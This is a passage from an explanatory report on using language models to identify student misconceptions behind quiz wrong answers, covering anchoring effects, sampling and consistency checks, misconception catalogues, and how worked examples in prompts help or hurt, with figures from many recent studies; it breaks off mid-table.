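A language model computes each token through a series of layers. To find which layers carry the anchor's influence, Huang and colleagues copied activations from one run of Llama 3.1 8B into another and observed how the answer changed. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered mainly in the layers before the middle. These layers come early in the computation of each token, not early in the written reasoning.

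The layers where an anchor has its influence may differ between models. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) traced the connections between a model's components. It also found the influence fairly early in Llama models, but in Qwen models the influence was concentrated in the middle and later layers. Within each model, high and low anchors shared about two thirds of the most important connections, so both seem to act through mostly the same route.

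Training a model to follow instructions changed which connections mattered most for anchoring, and a small set that accounted for it in the original model sometimes accounted for much less of it afterward. A company's update could also change how a model responds to anchors, so an analyst should repeat any anchoring test after switching versions.

### From numbers to students' beliefs

None of these experiments used students' wrong answers as anchors, so applying them to quiz analysis is an inference. The most useful parallel is probably Bose's contrast between known and invented quantities. A good model can work out that 50 − 23 is 27 and explain how checkpoint blockade works, but it rarely has information about what a particular class believes about either. Models have done little better than guessing at identifying the distractor students choose most often. If the prompt gives the most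 common wrong answer and nothing else about the class, the model is in much the same position as gpt-oss-120B with an invented commodity, and may rely heavily on that answer.

The parallel is imperfect because models' training data includes some information about students in general. Teachers and researchers have written about subtraction errors for decades, so a model may be able to predict several of them before it sees any answers. Its training data probably includes much less about how Mexican medical students misunderstand new immune therapies. On this reasoning, anchoring should be worse for specialised or recently introduced topics, even when the model has perfect knowledge of the subject matter.

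The question format may also matter. Owusu and colleagues used nine answer options, partly because the effect was unstable with fewer. With four options, as in many quizzes, both anchors had an effect in the expected direction on only 24 percent of questions for one instruction-tuned model and 36 percent for the other. Chance would give about 25 percent. But a model analysing a quiz writes an explanation instead of picking an option, so this result doesn't show that the most common wrong answer would have little effect.

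An analyst could roughly estimate a model's confidence by running the blind prompt several times. If the lists of misconceptions differ widely, the model has low confidence about what students believe, and the top wrong answer may influence it more. This is an untested extension of Owusu and Feldman's result. Stable lists would not prove that the model is right.

Cost is rarely a reason to choose a weaker model for this work, since Parker and Zavala-Cerna analysed 140 questions for about a dollar. A school may still prefer an open model for privacy, because it can run on the school's own computers. Qwen3 30B is a reasonable starting point, since it was the best of the open models Yeltekin tested. Yeltekin's results also suggest that reasoning ability helps with diagnosis, so it makes sense to leave reasoning switched on for accuracy and deal with the anchor by changing what goes into the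 prompt.

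## Collecting several explanations and checking each one

Once a model has found one believable explanation of a wrong answer, it may not look for another. An analyst can work around this by asking many times, testing each explanation and discarding the ones that fail. For the answer 33 to the question 50 − 23, the steps are:

1. In a dozen or more separate conversations, ask the model for one belief or faulty rule that would lead a student to 33, with the working that follows from it.
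2. Let the model reply that no plausible misconception leads to this answer.
3. Remove the final answer from each explanation, and see whether a person, a program or another model that doesn't know the student's answer gets 33 by following the rest.
4. Merge explanations that describe the same rule in different words.

The analyst then repeats the steps for 37 and 73. They merge explanations last because merging first might leave only the worst-written version of a good explanation, which might then fail the test.

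A dozen samples may be too few for rarer explanations. If an explanation appears in 10 percent of the model's replies, 12 samples will miss it 28 percent of the time, and 30 samples will miss it 4 percent of the time. At the price Parker and Zavala-Cerna paid, 30 samples for each of three distractors would cost about 70 cents per question. Even a large sample shows only how often the model writes an explanation, not how many students hold the belief.

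### Twelve explanations for each wrong answer

*Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, from November 2026, applied a version of this procedure to 2,220 mathematics word problems from the MathDial dataset, each with a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 12 explanations for each wrong answer while playing a confident seventh-grader who makes a single mistake. Its instructions were to commit to the mistake from the first sentence and keep each calculation correct, so that the error lay in the method. The model could reply "UNREACHABLE" if no single plausible mistake led to the answer.

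Two other models then filtered the explanations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B scored each one from 1 to 5 for how typical the error was of a seventh-grader, and the researchers kept those that scored at least 3. To test forward consistency, a small version of Llama read the problem and the explanation without its ending, then continued the work to a final answer. The explanation passed if that answer matched the original wrong one. Finally, gpt-oss-120B grouped the remaining explanations for each problem by misconception and kept one from each group.

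| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Explanations written | 26,584 |
| Top realism score | 67.3% |
| Lowest realism score | 23.8% |
| Forward-consistent | 42.9% |
| Kept after both filters and merging | 3,453, for 1,848 problems |

The final set had an average of 1.87 explanations per problem, and 52.6 percent of the problems had two or more. Many wrong answers have more than one workable explanation, so a single request could easily miss some of them. About one in six of the original problems ended up with no explanation.

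Explanations got the lowest realism score if their logic was incoherent or if they forced their way to the wrong answer. In one problem, Julia buys a package of plastic spoons, her husband gives her 5 more, she uses 3, and she then has 12. The task is to find how many spoons were in the package. The correct answer is 10, but the model was asked to explain the wrong answer 4. It wrote x − 3 + 5 = 12 and correctly found x = 10. It then added that, because Julia had used 3 of her original spoons, the package had held 10 − 6 = 4. The problem contains no 6, and this step only serves to turn 10 into 4.

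A better explanation is that the student subtracts both other numbers from 12, which gives 12 − 5 − 3 = 4. That rule is easy to state, and a teacher could test it on another problem.

The option to reply "UNREACHABLE" seems to have done little to prevent forced reasoning. Twelve attempts at 2,220 problems would make 26,640 replies, only 56 more than the number of explanations, so the model probably almost never used that option. Banning words such as "wait" didn't solve the problem either. In one explanation, the model reached the correct answer of 18, wrote "Wait, that's not right" despite the ban, and changed the answer to the required 36. An analyst can check whether a model will ever reply "UNREACHABLE" by including a few wrong answers that no student would plausibly reach, such as 81 for 50 − 23.

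### Faults that got through the filters

The researchers still kept some forced explanations. In another problem, Jason has to drive 120 miles in an hour and a half and spends the first half hour at 60 miles per hour. He must average 90 for the rest of the trip, but the wrong answer was 60. One of the three explanations they kept includes a correct calculation of 90, but concludes that the answer should be 60 because Jason has already driven at that speed. The spoons example has the same fault, though the reason given here is slightly more plausible.

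The researchers take the gap between 67.3 and 42.9 percent as evidence that believable explanations often fail to produce the right error. Some of the gap may instead come from the checker's errors. On 587 test problems, the checker recovered the simulated students' wrong answers from their own working only 70.2 percent of the time. If it passed sound explanations at that rate and never passed an unsound one, a pass rate of 42.9 percent would mean that about 61 percent of the explanations were sound, not far below the 67.3 percent with the top realism score.

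The checker may also have accepted some explanations it should have rejected. The researchers had trained it on the same 2,220 problems and wrong answers, so it may sometimes have recalled an answer from training instead of working it out from the explanation.

GPT-3.5 generated the student errors in MathDial, so the experiment also doesn't show how well the procedure explains real students' answers. Models judged whether the explanations were realistic and whether any were duplicates, and the researchers acknowledge that teachers might judge differently. The 3,453 explanations are possible causes of errors, but there is no data on how many students hold each belief, and some may not describe any real student.

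### Why a strong model can be a poor checker

The researchers told every model to continue the student's work and preserve its mistakes, but larger models kept correcting them, so the researchers trained a small checker. The table shows how often four of the models reached each outcome, as a percentage of the test problems.

| Checker | Student's wrong answer | Correct answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
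| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.6 | 70.4 | 8.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0 | 34.4 | 25.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B, low reasoning | 50.6 | 22.7 | 26.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained for the task | 70.2 | 4.6 | 25.2 |

Claude Opus 4.6 returned to the correct answer about 70 percent of the time, with or without worked examples in the prompt. An analyst who used it to test explanations would reject many good ones. Longer reasoning did not help the smaller gpt-oss-20B, which matched the student's answer 50.6 percent of the time on the low reasoning setting and 49.9 percent on the high setting.

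A model may also correct an error without saying so. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted an error into a model's written reasoning and made the model continue from there. The model openly corrected the error in 27 percent of cases. In other cases it reached the correct answer without mentioning the error, so a reader would notice the correction only by comparing the answer with the steps.

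Models also make mistakes when the misconception is clearly described to them. In *MalruleLib*, Chen, Liu and Sonkar (2026) told three large models exactly which false rule a student was following and asked for the student's answer to a new problem. The models predicted that answer correctly 47.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 68.5 percent when they solved problems themselves. If one of these models checked explanations in the same way, it would reject about half of the correct ones.

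Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, found a similar weakness in conversation. They told a model to play a student who had given a particular wrong answer, then sent it one of three kinds of teacher feedback. Suppose the student never borrows and wrote 33. Targeted feedback would explain borrowing, misaligned feedback would address another misconception, such as the belief that 0 − 3 is 3, and generic feedback would only say that the answer was wrong. A faithful imitation of the student should switch to the correct answer mostly after targeted feedback. Do and colleagues measured this with the Selective Flip Score:

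Selective Flip Score = F_T − (F_M + F_G) ÷ 2

Here F_T, F_M and F_G are the shares of cases in which the model switched to the correct answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. For Llama 3.3 70B on problems from *MalruleLib*, these were 0.91, 0.89 and 0.73, so the score is 0.91 − (0.89 + 0.73) ÷ 2 = 0.10. A perfect score is 1, and a score of 0 means that the kind of feedback made no difference on average. Models that were better at solving the problems tended to score lower, and gpt-oss-120B scored 0.02.

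The test is a little unfair, because the prompt gave the model the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it. A model given only the student's answer, 33, could reasonably respond to feedback about either borrowing or zero. But in a follow-up test, the models first explained their wrong answers. Several gave coherent reasoning that matched the intended misconception, then abandoned it after almost any feedback. Training on suitable examples helped considerably, raising one small model's score by 0.555.

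### The pull towards two different answers

These results seem to contradict the evidence that models rationalise whatever wrong answer a prompt supplies. Both findings may occur because the model drifts towards the most available answer. If the prompt contains the wrong answer and asks for an explanation, the explanation has to end at that answer. If the analyst hides the wrong answer and asks the model to continue, the most available answer is the correct one, which a capable model can find on its own.

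This account fits Zengaffinen and colleagues' observation that models usually solve a problem correctly before they invent errors. The spoons explanation shows both influences, since the model first solves the problem and gets 10, then changes the result to the 4 that the prompt required. The account is still an inference, because these experiments used different models and tasks.

If this is right, a model that writes explanations will tend to produce too many bad ones, and a strong model that checks them will tend to reject too many good ones. The analyst should therefore look at which answer the checker reached. If it reaches 33 without having seen that answer, the explanation has passed a hard test. If it reaches 37, the explanation probably describes a different error. If it reaches the correct answer, 27, the result is inconclusive, because either the explanation was too vague or the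 checker corrected the error.

For procedural errors, a computer program is a better checker because it applies the student's faulty rule without correcting it. *MalruleLib* contains 101 documented misconceptions from school mathematics, written as executable procedures. One of them is the rule that produced the answer 37. The same rule gives 124 for 408 − 384.

To check a belief about immunology, which can't be run in this way, the analyst can show a colleague the question and the belief and ask which option a student who held that belief would choose.

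### Working back to the answer or searching a catalogue

A cycle consistency check infers a misconception from a wrong answer, then tests whether that misconception leads back to the same answer. *Learning to Make Mistakes* (Ross and Andreas, 2025) introduces a training method called MISTAKE that is built around this check. One example asks for the range of the numbers 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10, which is 27. From the wrong answer 17, a model infers that the student thinks the range is the largest number, and this leads back to 17. From the wrong answer 2, it infers only that the student doesn't subtract the smallest number from the largest. A simulated student given that description answers 12 instead of 2, so the explanation fails the check because it is too vague.

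Ross and Andreas used the method to train Llama 3.1 8B. With no check applied, 22.56 percent of the wrong answers the model generated matched one written by an expert, compared with 37.14 percent of those that passed the check. Training also raised the model's score for identifying the misconception behind a wrong answer from 0.178 to 0.204, where 1 would mean that the right label always came first. A filter can increase the share of answers that match an expert's while removing rare errors along with bad ones. Throwing out every example that failed the check worked slightly worse than keeping them all and giving more weight to those that passed. An analyst should likewise review failed explanations before deleting them.

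Multiple-choice questions make the check easier to pass by luck. The simulated student in MISTAKE could see the options, so a vague misconception that led to a random choice among three wrong answers would pass a third of the time. Requiring an explanation to pass in three separate runs would reduce that chance to about 4 percent, though it would also reject more good explanations.

Eedi instead matched explanations to a catalogue of 546 misconception labels that tutors had used for 922 conversations with students. A model first guessed the student's misconception. A program then retrieved the labels closest to the guess in wording and meaning, and a model ranked them. Ranking with Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved the right label into first place in 73 of 229 cases. Giving Claude all 546 labels at once worked poorly. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) cites another study in which accuracy fell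 sharply as the number of candidate misconceptions grew.

Two explanations can be worded similarly but describe different mathematical errors. One student in Eedi's data answered 14 when asked for 7². The tutor labeled the error as confusing squaring with doubling, while the system labeled it as multiplying the base by the exponent. Both rules give 14 here, but for 7³, doubling still gives 14 and multiplying by the exponent gives 21.

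Retrieval can also preserve an anchor, because Eedi's system searches for labels that resemble the model's first guess. If the model first attributes 33 to a failure to borrow, the search may return several labels about borrowing and miss the belief about zero. Searching separately for each sampled explanation should reduce this risk.

A catalogue is probably most useful after the forward check, for naming the surviving explanations and finding duplicates. A match shows that tutors have seen the belief before, which a cycle check can't show. A surviving explanation with no match is still worth keeping, because a catalogue may lack misconceptions specific to a new course.

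### Asking for several explanations at once

Research on numerical estimates suggests that asking for five explanations in one reply, though simpler, can increase anchoring. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models for either one estimate or five weighted estimates, then averaged the five. With five estimates, the anchoring index for an irrelevant number fell from 0.946 to 0.338 for Qwen3 8B but rose from 0.039 to 0.197 for gpt-oss-120B.

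Jhang presents those figures as descriptive, but in one of the planned tests, asking for five estimates clearly increased gpt-oss-120B's error. The prompt stated that an event had happened and asked how likely it was, so the error was the distance from 100 percent. gpt-oss-120B's error rose by 10.68 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 5.5's fell by about 4. Averaging may explain part of the increase, since five estimates can't average 100 percent unless all of them are 100 percent.

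Analysts don't average explanations, so that harm may not apply here. But five explanations in one reply depend on each other, because the earlier ones are in the model's context when it writes the later ones. Asking for each explanation in a separate conversation avoids this, although an anchor in the prompt will still affect all of them.

Asking for five also puts a number in the prompt. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, had six models look for grammatical errors in 123 passages by learners of English. Some prompts overstated the number of errors by two, and others understated it by two. Two GPT and two Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors with the higher number than with the lower one, which is 82 to 94 percent of the difference of four. The counts from two Gemini models barely changed, but those models missed many errors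 with either number.

In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only one when given no number. When told there were six, it reported the same error and five that didn't exist, including spaces before punctuation marks. On another passage, a low number in the prompt reduced the errors Claude Haiku 4.5 reported from 11 to 2. Yang notes that the models may simply have been following instructions, and recommends leaving the expected number out of the prompt.

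Asking a model for five misconceptions could have a similar effect to falsely stating that five exist, though the two aren't quite the same. The model might invent beliefs to reach five, or stop at five when there are more. Asking for "the misconception" behind an answer also implies that there is only one. Sampling in separate conversations avoids this, because the analyst determines the number of different explanations only after testing and merging them.

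### When more than one explanation survives

More reasoning by the model can't establish which of the surviving explanations is true of a particular student. *Probe Before You Preach* (Xu and Yu, 2026) gives the example of a student who answers −4 to (−2)². The student may have squared 2 and then put the minus sign in front, or may have multiplied −2 by the exponent 2. If the model sees only the question and the answer, its reasoning adds no new information about the student. In the earlier example, where 20 students wrote 33, even an ideal analyst who had to name one cause for each student would be wrong about 8 of them.

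A follow-up question can distinguish between the explanations, as 52 − 27 would for the answer 33. For (−3)², a student who misplaces the minus sign should answer −9, one who multiplies by the exponent should answer −6, and one who made a slip the first time should now give the correct answer, 9. The question (−2)³ would be a poor choice, because misplacing the minus sign gives −8, which is also the correct answer. If the students have already left the course, the analyst can search the rest of the quiz for a question on which the remaining explanations lead to different answers.

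## Adding examples of correct and incorrect reasoning to the prompt

Repeated sampling yields more explanations, but every prompt still gives the model a wrong answer to explain. Parker and Zavala-Cerna proposed a balanced set of examples, some with correct reasoning and some with incorrect, which the model would read before that answer. The examples could show that the most common wrong answer may come from one misconception, several, or none. Reading an analysis that ends in "no misconception" may make the model more likely to reach that conclusion itself, and reading about two routes to the same answer may make it more likely to consider a second route.

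The proposal doesn't say what the examples should contain. "Correct reasoning" could mean a worked solution, a sensible analysis of an error, or the thinking of a student who understood the question. In the examples below, it means the student's thinking.

### A set of six examples

| Case | Question and student's answer | What the analysis should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Top wrong answer, one misconception | 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 | The student adds the top numbers and adds the bottom numbers |
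| Top wrong answer, two misconceptions | 50 − 23 = 33 | The student never borrows, or believes that 0 − 3 is 3 |
| Top wrong answer, unclear wording | Whole numbers between 3 and 8: 6 | The student counts 3 and 8 as well; no misconception |
| Rarely chosen option, real misconception | Largest of 0.45, 0.3 and 0.128: 0.3 | The student thinks tenths always beat hundredths and thousandths |
| Right answer, sound reasoning | 20 percent of 50 is 10, "because a tenth is 5" | No misconception |
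| Right answer, faulty reasoning | 16/64 = 1/4, "because the 6s cancel" | The student crosses out matching digits |

In the decimals example, the most common wrong answer would be 0.128, chosen by students who notice that 128 is more than 45. A model that explained only that answer would miss the different belief that leads students to choose 0.3. In the last example, crossing out the 6s happens to give the right answer, but crossing out the 2s in 12/24 gives 1/4 instead of 1/2.

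These examples are invented, so their author can decide what caused each answer. An analyst who uses real examples instead needs evidence of the cause, such as students' replies to a follow-up question. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* also has usable explanations of wrong answers. In one of its problems, a bracelet takes 12 large beads and 24 small ones, and Caitlin has 264 of each. The correct number of bracelets is 11, and the wrong answer is 22. A student could get 22 by checking only the large beads, or by checking both and choosing the bigger result because Caitlin wants as many bracelets as possible. The analyst should choose the explanations by hand, because in another one from the same set, the student reaches 11 and then doubles it for no reason.

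This set of examples needs more data than the medical course prompt contained. The prompt must give the count for every distractor if the model is to identify a rarely chosen option, and it must include students' written work if the model is to detect faulty reasoning behind a right answer. An analyst who has only the counts should leave out the last two examples. An analyst who has only the most common wrong answer should add the counts before adding any examples.

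### Two examples in full

The subtraction example might read as follows in the prompt:

> Students were asked for 50 − 23, with the options 27, 33, 37 and 73. The correct answer is 27, but 20 students chose 33, 8 chose 37 and 1 chose 73. Two misconceptions lead to 33. A student who always takes the smaller digit from the larger gets 3 − 0 = 3 and 5 − 2 = 3. A student who believes that zero minus a number is that number gets 0 − 3 = 3, then 5 − 2 = 3. The counts do not show which misconception is more common, but the question 52 − 27 would separate them, because the first student would write 35 and the second would write 25. A student who chooses 37 borrows a ten to get 10 − 3 = 7 but leaves the 5 as it was, so 5 − 2 = 3. The misconception here is that borrowing does not change the next column. The student who chose 73 probably misread the minus sign and added, which is a slip rather than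 a misconception.

The unclear question needs a different verdict on its top wrong answer:

One example asks how many whole numbers there are between 3 and 8, with the options 4, 5, 6 and 11. The correct answer is 4, but 31 students chose 6, 7 chose 5 and 1 chose 11. The question does not say whether to count 3 and 8, and a student who counts both gets 6. That is a reasonable reading, so this answer is not evidence of a misconception. Students who chose 5 may believe that subtracting two whole numbers gives how many lie between them, but this is uncertain because counting only one of the two ends also gives 5. The student who chose 11 probably added 3 and 8, which is a slip. A better question would be "How many whole numbers are greater than 3 and less than 8?"

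In this second example, the only entry on the list comes from an answer seven students gave, and the most popular wrong answer adds nothing. An anchored model is least likely to produce this pattern unprompted. The teacher can also use the reworded question to check the analysis, because students who had only counted the ends should now answer 4, while those who subtract should still answer 5.

Both analyses include the steps that lead to each wrong answer. Research on training suggests that such steps matter. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, trained three small models on algebra errors. Models trained only on the final wrong answers reproduced the intended error less than 30 percent of the time, however many examples they were given. When the examples included the steps, the models could learn to reproduce it over 90 percent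 of the time. Examples in a prompt don't change a model as training does, but without the steps they too can hardly show where an error occurs.

### Examples as new anchors

Worked examples can also bias the analysis they are meant to improve. A misconception in an example may reappear in the analysis of an unrelated question, and the layout may carry over too. If every example lists two misconceptions, the model may list two each time, much as the models in Yang's grammar experiment reported roughly the number of errors the prompt implied. If the top wrong answer is always option B, the model may favour B. Turpin's 2023 experiment produced that kind of error just by using examples whose correct answers were all in the same position.

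The examples therefore have to be balanced in the number of misconceptions per example, the position of the top wrong answer, and how often an error has no misconception behind it. The last of these has no neutral setting. In the set above, one of the four wrong answers comes from unclear wording, and a model might infer that a quarter of all top wrong answers do. If the real share in a well-edited quiz is closer to one in twenty, the examples could make the model dismiss real misconceptions. An analyst who has already investigated a few dozen questions can use the share found there. Otherwise, it seems sensible to state in the prompt that the mix of examples is not evidence of how common each case is, though a model may ignore that.

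Correct examples can lower a model's accuracy if they differ in kind from the question that follows. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, gave models 32 sentences labelled as positive or negative, then asked them to label a new one. They replaced some of the sentences with edited versions, such as "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", and updated the labels so that every example was still correct. With all 32 replaced, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 98.2 to 66.0 percent. Irrelevant sentences such as "The sun rises in the east" lowered accuracy much less, so the drop was not simply due to unhelpful examples.

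Results for the largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models barely changed in that test, so a mismatch is a bigger concern for a school running a small model on its own computers than for someone using a leading commercial model.

Examples that closely resemble the target question can make a model's answers worse on reasoning tasks. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the most similar available examples with the least similar ones. Similar examples helped models sort banking queries into categories. On geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories, they did worse than either the least similar examples or an unselected set. The researchers' explanation is that two problems can look alike and still need different methods. Problems that look alike can also differ in whether they trigger an error. For example, a student who has trouble only with zero may get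 50 − 23 wrong but gets 52 − 27 right.

These results suggest using examples that match the target in form but not in content, with the same fields, the same kind of student data and a similar number of options. For an immunology quiz, the examples could cover physiology or genetics, so that the model sees how to analyse a biomedical error without being given a belief about T cells. Nobody seems to have tested this compromise.

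The order of the examples also affects accuracy, but the effect differs between models. Qiu and colleagues put the altered sentences at the beginning, in the middle or at the end of the list. When 28 of the 32 sentences were altered, Llama 2 7B was least accurate with the altered ones last, at 58.1 percent, compared with 72.9 percent when they were scattered at random. The paper concludes that smaller models are especially sensitive to the most recent examples, but its results for Llama 3.1 8B show the opposite, with accuracy of 85.2 percent when the 28 altered sentences came first and 92.8 percent when they came last.

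Example order can also affect much stronger models. Chung and colleagues arranged the same geometry examples either in a smooth progression of ideas or with abrupt changes of direction. With 16 examples, GPT-5.2 solved 80.4 percent of the problems after the smooth sequence and 72.7 percent after the abrupt one. With 128 examples, the difference was less than a percentage point, although order generally mattered more in the paper as examples were added. An analyst with six examples can run the analysis in several random orders and look more closely at misconceptions that appear in only one.

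To find out whether a particular example is helping, the analyst can remove it and run the analysis again. Qiu and colleagues define an example's usefulness in this way:

usefulness of an example = error rate without it − error rate with it

If the model misses 36 percent of the known misconceptions without the decimals example and 30 percent with it, the example's benefit is 6 percentage points. A negative benefit means the example makes the model miss more misconceptions, even if everything in it is true. Testing six examples this way takes six extra runs and a set of questions whose misconceptions the analyst already knows.

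### Results from student errors

The closest experiment with prompts is in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, which tested whether models could continue a student's flawed work to the student's wrong answer, and also tried adding five hand-picked examples. The table gives percentages of the 587 test problems, first without the examples and then with them.

| Model | Student's wrong answer | Correct answer | Another answer |
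|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0 → 51.8 | 34.4 → 38.7 | 25.6 → 9.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.6 → 25.7 | 70.4 → 70.7 | 8.0 → 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.8 → 32.2 | 48.9 → 64.7 | 15.3 → 3.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning | 49.9 → 61.7 | 17.9 → 22.3 | 32.2 → 16.0 |

(The paper's appendix gives slightly different figures for Sonnet 4.6 with examples, including 52.3 percent instead of 51.8.)

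Adding examples raised the share of responses that matched the student's answer in 11 of the 14 comparisons across all models and settings. But the share that returned to the correct answer also rose in 12 of the 14. The decrease was mostly in the third kind of result, where the model reached some other number.

This makes the improvement less impressive than it looks. Among cases where Sonnet 4.6 gave either the student's answer or the correct one, it gave the student's answer 54 percent of the time without examples and 57 percent with them. For gpt-oss-20b, the share stayed at about 73 percent. The examples seem to have made the models more likely to give one of these two answers, but not much more likely to choose the student's over the correct one. They may have taught the models how to lay out the work or where to stop. Adding a persona instead of examples had the opposite effect on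 Sonnet 4.6. Matches with the student's answer rose only to 45.0 percent, but returns to the correct answer fell to 28.8 percent.

Continuing a student's work also differs from diagnosing it, because a prompt asking for a diagnosis includes the wrong answer. Still, the experiment shows that five good examples can change how a model handles errors, though not necessarily in the way the analyst wanted.

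The algebra study that showed the importance of steps also supports including correct reasoning. The researchers first trained each model to solve 16 types of equation, then taught it a single misconception, such as multiplying only the first term in a bracket. The models began to make errors even on equations where the misconception did not apply. Mixing correct solutions into the training data largely fixed this. In many cases, one correct example for every four with the misconception was enough to limit the error to equations where the misconception applied.

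By analogy, a prompt full of errors might lead a model to see misconceptions everywhere, and a few examples of sound reasoning might reduce that tendency. But when the researchers in the same study trained a model on ten misconceptions at once, with no correct examples mixed in, its accuracy in solving equations rose from 93 to 98 percent. They suggest that seeing many kinds of error helps a model tell right from wrong. If that carried over to prompts, variety among the errors might matter more than the ratio of correct to incorrect examples.

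Even with 80 training examples per misconception, nine of the ten misconceptions fell short of the researchers' 90 percent target. A prompt of the kind described here contains only six examples in total, so it cannot teach a model new misconceptions and can at best change how the model uses those it has already learned.

### Worked examples and reasoning models

Examples may also make a model reason worse. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, gave five reasoning models difficult questions together with long, high-quality solutions to related problems. Accuracy fell for every model. On a 2025 mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 percentage points, and three examples lowered it by up to 35. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points with one example and 4 to 8 with three.

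The researchers attribute the errors to models sometimes copying steps from an example because its wording resembled the new question, and sometimes failing to adapt a useful method. In one case, the example dealt with pairs of neighbours, while the new question was about choosing chairs from a row so that no three consecutive chairs were chosen. The model ruled out choosing any two neighbouring chairs, which is a much stricter rule.

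Wang and colleagues' illustration of copying is weaker. A model took from an example the idea of splitting the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each add up to 18, and applied it to a question about divisibility by 22. They call this a mistake, but if the number uses each digit once, it can be divisible by 11, and so by 22, only if the digits in odd positions and those in even positions each add up to 18.

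A change to the procedure gave better support for the copying account. The researchers showed the model an example while it wrote its reasoning, then removed the example before it answered. This worked better than the ordinary one-example prompt, but not as well as using no example.

The largest model in those tests had 32 billion parameters, and the examples were whole solutions chosen for their similarity to the question, a method that did badly in the experiments on similarity. Chung and colleagues report that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ improved as the number of examples grew towards 128, while models without reasoning training often got worse. The gains were uneven even among reasoning models. Qwen3 14B solved 66 percent of geometry problems with 16 examples, 65 percent with 64 and 73 percent with 128, and GPT-5.2 stayed at about 76 percent throughout. These results don't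 contradict the losses from one to three examples, because the two experiments cover different ranges, neither of which includes six examples.

Current models can still learn from examples when a task requires it. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80 percent accuracy with 32 examples on a task about tracking positions in a network, with its reasoning switched off. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) is more relevant to this remedy. Its models often failed on images that did not match what they had learned about the world. Examples greatly improved their answers on these images and left their answers on ordinary ones largely unaffected. Quiz examples would ideally work the same way, helping the model identify second causes and unclear wording without making its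 analysis of simple errors worse. However, they would have to overcome a different bias, one that comes partly from an answer in the prompt.

Wang and colleagues also found a way to keep the benefit of an example without having it in the prompt when the model solves the question. The model first compares the example with the new question and writes down which methods carry over, then solves the question using only those notes. This raised GPT-4.1's score on the mathematics competition from 34 to 48 percent. Some of the method's gains may come from the extra computation. A 14-billion-parameter model improved from 50 to 54 percent with this method, but reached 51.3 percent by answering three times and taking the most common answer.

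An analyst can adapt the idea by asking a model, in a separate conversation, to draw general lessons from the six examples. The prompt for the real quiz would then contain only those lessons, such as "check whether a second belief leads to the same answer". The model would have less to copy because the prompt would contain no digits or decimals.

### Earlier experiments with wrong examples

Researchers have been putting mistakes into prompts for years, mostly to help models avoid them. Contrasting a correct example with an incorrect one did poorly in *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2025). They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo two examples for each question in seven sets of reasoning problems. Using one correct and one incorrect example scored the same as using two similar correct ones on three sets and lower on the other four. The contrasting pair also scored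 lower than no examples on six of the seven sets.

Wrong examples were more useful for choosing what to put in the prompt than for showing to the model. For each new question, the researchers found a similar question that the model had previously got wrong, then added a correctly solved problem resembling that earlier question to the prompt. Pairing this problem with an example similar to the new question gave better results on six of the seven sets than using two examples similar to the new question. An analyst could do the same by collecting questions on which the model missed a misconception and writing careful analyses of similar questions to use as examples.

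*No Need for Explanations* (2025) was more favourable to showing wrong answers beside right ones. It tested seven models on such prompts, with and without written explanations of the mistakes, and concluded that models can learn from the mistakes without the explanations. The right answer may be enough for a model learning to avoid an error, but the analyst has to describe a student's error, which requires knowing how the student made it.

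Qiu and colleagues summarise other early studies, from 2022 and 2023, on how much the correctness of an example matters. These studies found that examples show a model which answers are possible, what the questions look like and how to set out a reply, as well as the rule that links a question to its answer. When researchers changed the labels on examples, larger models could work out the new rule and follow it. A capable model may therefore learn a mistaken analysis as readily as a sound one, which is a reason to have a second person check the six examples.

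More recent results also suggest that a model may learn little from the reasoning in a small set of examples. Chung and colleagues kept the geometry questions and answers in their examples but replaced every solution with the same unrelated one. With 16 examples, Qwen3 8B scored 57.6 percent with either the original solutions or the unrelated one, and Qwen3 14B did slightly better with the unrelated one. The original solutions led to higher scores only with 128 examples. An analyst who sees an improvement after adding six careful analyses can't assume the analyses caused it.

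### Two meanings of "calibrate"

Parker and Zavala-Cerna hope that examples would "better calibrate" the model. In statistics, a model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model gives 20 explanations, each with 90 percent confidence, and follow-up questions to students confirm 12 of them, it was right 60 percent of the time and overconfident by 30 percentage points. With only 20 cases, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 78 percent, which is still well below 90.

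The medical course study did not ask for confidence figures, and its proposal is meant to help the model distinguish genuine misconceptions from the anchor, which is a separate ability from calibration. A model that gave all 20 explanations 60 percent confidence would be well calibrated, because 12 were confirmed, but a teacher could not tell which 12 to trust. Giving those 12 explanations 90 percent and the other eight 30 percent would separate the two groups perfectly, although the figures would be somewhat miscalibrated.

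Examples with verdicts such as "uncertain" might make the model sound more cautious about everything, which would reduce overconfidence without helping it find the right explanations. If the examples contain percentages, the model may simply reuse them. Even if the examples both reduced overconfidence and helped the model find the right explanations, they would not bring back misconceptions that it never listed.

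### A direct test

There appears to be no published test of this remedy for misconception analysis. One would need at least five versions of the prompt, identical except for what comes before the target question:

| Version | Material before the question |
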